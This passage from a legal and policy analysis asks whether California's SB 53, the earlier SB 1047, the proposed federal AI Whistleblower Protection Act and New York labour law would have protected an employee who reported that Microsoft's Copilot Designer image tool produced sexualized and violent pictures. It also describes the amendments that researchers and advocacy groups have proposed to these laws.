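California came close to a broader law with SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization. The bill was by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because he thought it lacked an empirical basis, though he agreed with its goals, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* (2025). He then set up a group of experts to advise on a replacement, and their June 2025 report also recommended covering contractors and third parties.

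Early drafts of SB 53 were similarly broad about who could report. Between September 2 and September 5, 2025, amendments replaced dozens of lines and limited the protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. Wiener later said he could not recall the details, and his office would not say who had been involved. Ganz and Koch say that protection for outside organizations that test AI models was also dropped at the last minute.

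Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version to the Public Press. He said that if the protections covered too many people, more of them might use the law unfairly against companies, and that developers had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, replied that the broadest scope best protects both whistleblowers and the public. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy objected to the limits on which people and threats the law covers. She said SB 53 would be "nowhere near good enough" if it were the only AI safety law California ever signed.

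SB 53 protects reports to managers or government officials, not public disclosures, which weakens Gandhi's concern about trade secrets. The act also exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and directs the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. A contractor who used those channels would pose little more risk to a company's secrets than an employee would.

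However, the September amendments are not the reason Jones's subject falls outside the law. The legislature's findings describe the act as addressing serious risks from "the very most advanced" AI systems, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. SB 1047 had much the same focus. Its whistleblower section applied to violations of the bill and to "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. The Public Press describes the bill more broadly, as covering any risk of serious harm. SB 1047 would have protected more people than SB 53, but it would not have covered sexualized images either.

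### Does protection start only after harm?

Under section 1107.1 of SB 53, as published by FindLaw, covered employees may report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and such a risk exists before anyone is hurt. They may also report violations that need not have harmed anyone, such as a misleading safety statement. The Public Press reported that the law mostly protects people only once harm has occurred, reasoning that employees may report four types of critical safety incident and that three of them require death or injury to have happened already. The text does not support this, because the whistleblower sections use the list of incidents to determine which employees are covered, not to limit what they may report.

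The criticism is fairer for dangers below the catastrophic threshold, where SB 53's protection often does begin too late. An employee who fears that a model will escape control and injure one person has no catastrophic risk to report. If the injury happens and the developer fails to notify the state within 15 days, the employee can report that failure as a violation of the law. Rosenberg also complained that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The statute requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but few engineers could say with confidence whether a flaw might injure 40 people or 60.

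California had not changed these provisions as of January 1, 2026, and Wiener had said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law. Any amendment passed during 2026 would ordinarily take effect in January 2027, unless the legislature treated it as urgent. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to advise by January 1, 2027 on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not require a review of "catastrophic risk" or "covered employee", the two definitions that would have excluded Jones even if he had worked for a frontier developer in California.

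## Would the proposed federal bill have protected him?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have come much closer than SB 53 to protecting Jones, because it has no computing threshold and does not require a catastrophe. He would still have needed a reasonable belief either that Microsoft had broken a federal law or that it had failed to respond properly to a serious danger. He could have argued either from what he wrote, but neither argument was sure to succeed. He would also have had little to sue over, since Microsoft is not known to have punished him.

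### What federal law offered in 2024

No general federal statute protected private-sector whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that existing laws mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and generally not warnings about AI safety. Railroad workers, for example, are protected when they report hazardous safety conditions (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of dangers that break no law, but only by government employees.

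The law that came closest to protecting Jones was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Microsoft is publicly traded, but Jones wrote about harm to users, not about investors. The act also covers reports of wire fraud, so a lawyer might have tried to argue that the marketing of Copilot Designer was wire fraud. Jones would then have needed a reasonable belief that Microsoft meant to cheat its customers, and he never alleged that it did.

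### Who and what the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. It would apply in every state, whatever the worker's job involves. Jones would clearly have been a "covered individual".

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". It uses the first term for a security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology "by theft or other means". The vulnerability Jones found in December 2023 does not fit that definition, because it let users generate forbidden pictures but did not give them the model.

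He would therefore have had to report an AI violation, which can take two forms. One is a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. His best argument here would have been that the marketing was deceptive under the FTC Act, but it would have had the same weakness as in California, because he never called the marketing unlawful.

The bill does not cover violations of state law, so it would not protect an employee who reported a breach of SB 53. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., July 2026), a paper from AIWI and the think tank CARMA (Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment), proposes that the bill also cover violations of state AI laws. That would have done little for Jones, who named no state law either.

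### A substantial and specific danger

The other form of AI violation is a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill takes the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the Whistleblower Protection Act, so courts would probably look to cases under that law.

The leading case is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* that her force had too few officers. The Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed three factors for judging whether an employee has disclosed such a danger:

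- how likely the harm is, since a danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions does not count;
- how soon the harm may occur;
- how serious its consequences would be.

The first two factors affect whether the danger is specific, and the third affects whether it is substantial. In a second ruling in 2010, the court decided that Chambers had disclosed a substantial and specific danger when she said that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway with too few officers on patrol. That danger is far smaller than 50 deaths in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues also note that courts have not required a catastrophe.

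Jones would have had a strong case on the first two factors if the harm was a child seeing a sexualized or violent picture. The tool was already producing such pictures, sometimes from innocent prompts, and Microsoft was offering it to users of any age. For the third factor, he could have cited the research in OpenAI's system card that linked such imagery to harm to the well-being of women and girls, since the phrase "public health" does not exclude mental health.

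Microsoft would have answered that a disturbing picture is not an injury. Jones documented images, but he did not identify a child harmed by them or estimate how many children had seen them. A picture of a woman in lingerie on the hood of a car may upset a child without causing lasting damage, and children can find similar pictures elsewhere online. If Copilot Designer rarely produced such images, few children would have seen them.

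Microsoft probably had the stronger argument, given the letters as Jones wrote them. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. The pictures Jones reported certainly existed, but the seriousness of their effects was in doubt. He would have had to prove only that he reasonably believed in the danger, and evidence from a pediatrician or a survey of young users would have made that belief much easier to defend.

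The problem he reported in December may more easily count as serious. A way around the filters could let someone make sexual or violent images of a real person, and the Swift pictures had shown by late January how much harm such images can do. But nobody has shown that Jones's technique could produce them.

### Microsoft's investigation as a defense

The bill covers a *failure to respond appropriately* to a serious danger, so the danger alone would not have been enough to protect Jones. Gitau and colleagues write that no other federal whistleblower law contains this requirement. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and they warn that an employer could point to any response, "however cosmetic or insufficient", to argue that the employee's report is not protected.

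Microsoft could have cited much in its defense, including its investigation of the December vulnerability and the meetings it arranged for Jones. A court might have found this response adequate even though the tool kept making the pictures.

Jones could have replied that the investigation did not address his complaint about ordinary prompts. By his account, Microsoft had refused to withdraw the product over that complaint, or even to add a warning.

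His position would have improved with time. On December 1, when he first told his managers about the vulnerability, Microsoft had not yet had a chance to respond, so he could hardly have believed it had failed to. By March 6 he had three months of correspondence to cite. The clause therefore gives the least protection to an employee's first internal warning, the step companies usually say they want employees to take.

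Gitau and colleagues say that a whistleblower would have to establish both that there was a danger and that the employer's response was inadequate. That somewhat overstates the burden, since the bill also protects a person who reasonably believes that the conduct is a violation. But a reasonable belief is hard to form about a standard that nobody has defined. Gitau and colleagues propose deleting the words about the employer's response, so that reporting a substantial and specific danger would be enough.

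### Whether Copilot Designer is a "common commercial product"

The bill's definition of an "artificial system" excludes any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", and gives a word processor and a map navigation system as examples. Microsoft advertised Copilot during the Super Bowl, so it could have argued that Copilot Designer was a common commercial product.

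This argument would probably have failed. Unlike a word processor, which still works without its AI features, Copilot Designer does nothing without its image model. The exclusion also limits only the term "artificial system", which one of the bill's five definitions of artificial intelligence does not use. That definition covers "a set of techniques, including machine learning", designed to approximate a cognitive task, which describes DALL-E 3 fairly well.

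An image generator built into Microsoft Word would be a harder case. It could use the same model and produce the same picture, but Microsoft could argue that the bill's example excludes it. This dispute will become more common as companies add AI to more of their ordinary software.

### Which of his reports went to the right people

Jones's letters to the FTC and to Washington state's members of Congress would have gone to recipients the bill covers. The bill lists "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress", which removes the doubt SB 53 leaves. His meeting with Senate committee staff would probably have qualified too, because a committee ordinarily receives information through its staff.

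It is less clear whether the bill would have protected Jones's letter to Washington's attorney general. "The Attorney General" in a federal statute normally means the head of the US Justice Department. But the bill also lists "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without requiring it to be federal, and a state attorney general's office could count because it enforces the law. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to name state attorneys general in the bill.

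Inside Microsoft, the bill would have covered reports to Jones's managers and to anyone he reasonably believed could investigate or fix the problem. That includes the security incident staff, who turned him away, because his leadership team had sent him to them and he could reasonably believe they had that authority. The Office of Responsible AI also qualifies. Microsoft's board committee probably does too, although the company could have argued that outside directors do not "work for" it. The bill does not address reports to a mixed audience, such as his post on the internal forum, which reached some people who could act and thousands who could not.

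The bill would not have protected Jones's submission through OpenAI's website or his letter to its board, because OpenAI was not his employer. It also would not have protected his LinkedIn posts or what he told CNBC, though the CNBC disclosure seems to have done the most to change the product. Bullock and Arnold think that the bill probably leaves disclosures to the media unprotected "for better or worse", and they point to companies' legitimate interest in their trade secrets.

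### Whether the demand to delete his letter was retaliation

The bill forbids an employer to "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass" or otherwise discriminate against someone in the terms of their work because of a protected report. Microsoft's demand that Jones take down his December letter would probably not have broken this rule. The demand did not change his job or pay, and he did not describe any threat of discipline. Microsoft was also reacting to a public letter, which the bill does not protect.

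Gitau and colleagues propose two relevant amendments. One, modeled on Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 21F-17, would forbid employers to "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" protected reports. The bill already prevents companies from using a contract to waive an employee's rights. But an employee who has signed a broad confidentiality agreement may stay silent without learning that it is unenforceable. The amendment would make it unlawful for an employer to use the agreement to discourage protected reports.

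That amendment alone would probably not have helped Jones. The SEC rule applies even if the company did not stop anyone from reporting, so it would not have mattered that he later wrote to Congress. But he would have had to show that an order to delete a LinkedIn post discouraged him from going to the authorities, and the order did not mention the authorities.

The other amendment would protect public disclosure in any of three situations: the employee has already reported the problem and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period, the danger is imminent and serious, or using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. Jones published his letter 13 days after his first internal report and five days after he wrote to OpenAI. Microsoft had closed his case on the day he filed it, which suggests that giving Microsoft more time would have achieved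 little, but five days is a short time for OpenAI to examine a security flaw. He would have had a much stronger claim to protection for his LinkedIn post of March 6, which followed three months of reports.

With both amendments in force, demanding the deletion of a protected post would plausibly have been a violation. Federal employees already have some protection for disclosing information directly to the public, although Gitau and colleagues describe such protection as unprecedented in the US. Chambers, for example, won her case over statements to a newspaper.

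### If Microsoft had punished him

Under the bill, Jones would have started with a complaint to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, he could have taken the case to federal court and asked for a jury. The bill's burden of proof comes from a law for airline workers. As under section 1102.5, Jones would have had to show that his report contributed to the punishment, and Microsoft would then have needed clear and convincing evidence to defend the punishment.

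The airline law also gives workers only 90 days to file their complaint. The bill's longer limits, which run to several years, apply to the later lawsuit, so an employee who relied on them might miss the 90-day deadline.

An employee who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Double back pay is worth nothing to someone who kept his job, as Jones did. The bill also does not fine the employer. Gitau and colleagues suggest a civil penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation.

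In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this happened within weeks of her objecting to a risky launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she was dismissed for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her concerns were similar to Jones's, but she lost her job, so the bill's remedies would have been relevant to her. The timing would have helped her show a link between her warning and her dismissal, and OpenAI would have needed strong evidence for its stated reason. But she would first have had to show that her warning was a protected report, and a company that has not yet launched a product can say that it is still deciding how to respond to the danger. Gitau and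 colleagues also propose presuming retaliation when punishment follows a protected report within 90 days. That would make the link easier to show, but she would still have to prove that her warning was protected.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced S. 1792 on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The following month, 22 groups wrote to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee in support, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. According to the legislative tracker wtfvote.us, the bill's latest recorded action in mid-2026 was still its referral to that committee on the day Grassley introduced it. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

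Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also tried to attach the proposal to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues call their amendment, SA 6115, "nearly identical" to S. 1792. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists it among more than 200 amendments to the defense bill and shows that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table". This means senators did not reject the amendment and could take it up later. There is no public sign that they have voted on it.

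Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included a different whistleblower clause in their discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have blocked some state AI laws for three years. Other parts of the draft use a definition of catastrophic risk much like SB 53's, but the whistleblower clause does not. It protects employees throughout the economy who report any violation of federal law related to AI, and it has no exclusion for common commercial products.

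It is less clear whether the clause protects reports of dangers that break no law. Bullock (2026) says in *Congress Should Do Something* that it does not, and considers this a serious defect because state laws already protect many reports of lawbreaking. But the clause also covers "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the federal employees' statute, one of which contains the substantial and specific danger standard. If a court applied that standard to private employees, Jones would have done better under the draft than under S. 1792, since he would not have had to show that Microsoft responded badly. A court might instead decide that the reference to a law about government workers gives private employees no additional protection. Bullock reports that Trahan's office has signaled it may be willing to fix the clause.

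On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, which contained "not one word" of the draft's whistleblower protections, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 4 the bill was one of three major frontier AI proposals in Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws.

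New York already has such a law. Since 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has protected private-sector employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a practice that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The protection does not depend on whether the employer responded appropriately. If Jones had worked in New York, he could have relied on it in 2024 for his reports to his managers, Congress and the FTC, though he would have had to persuade a court that the pictures were dangerous enough.
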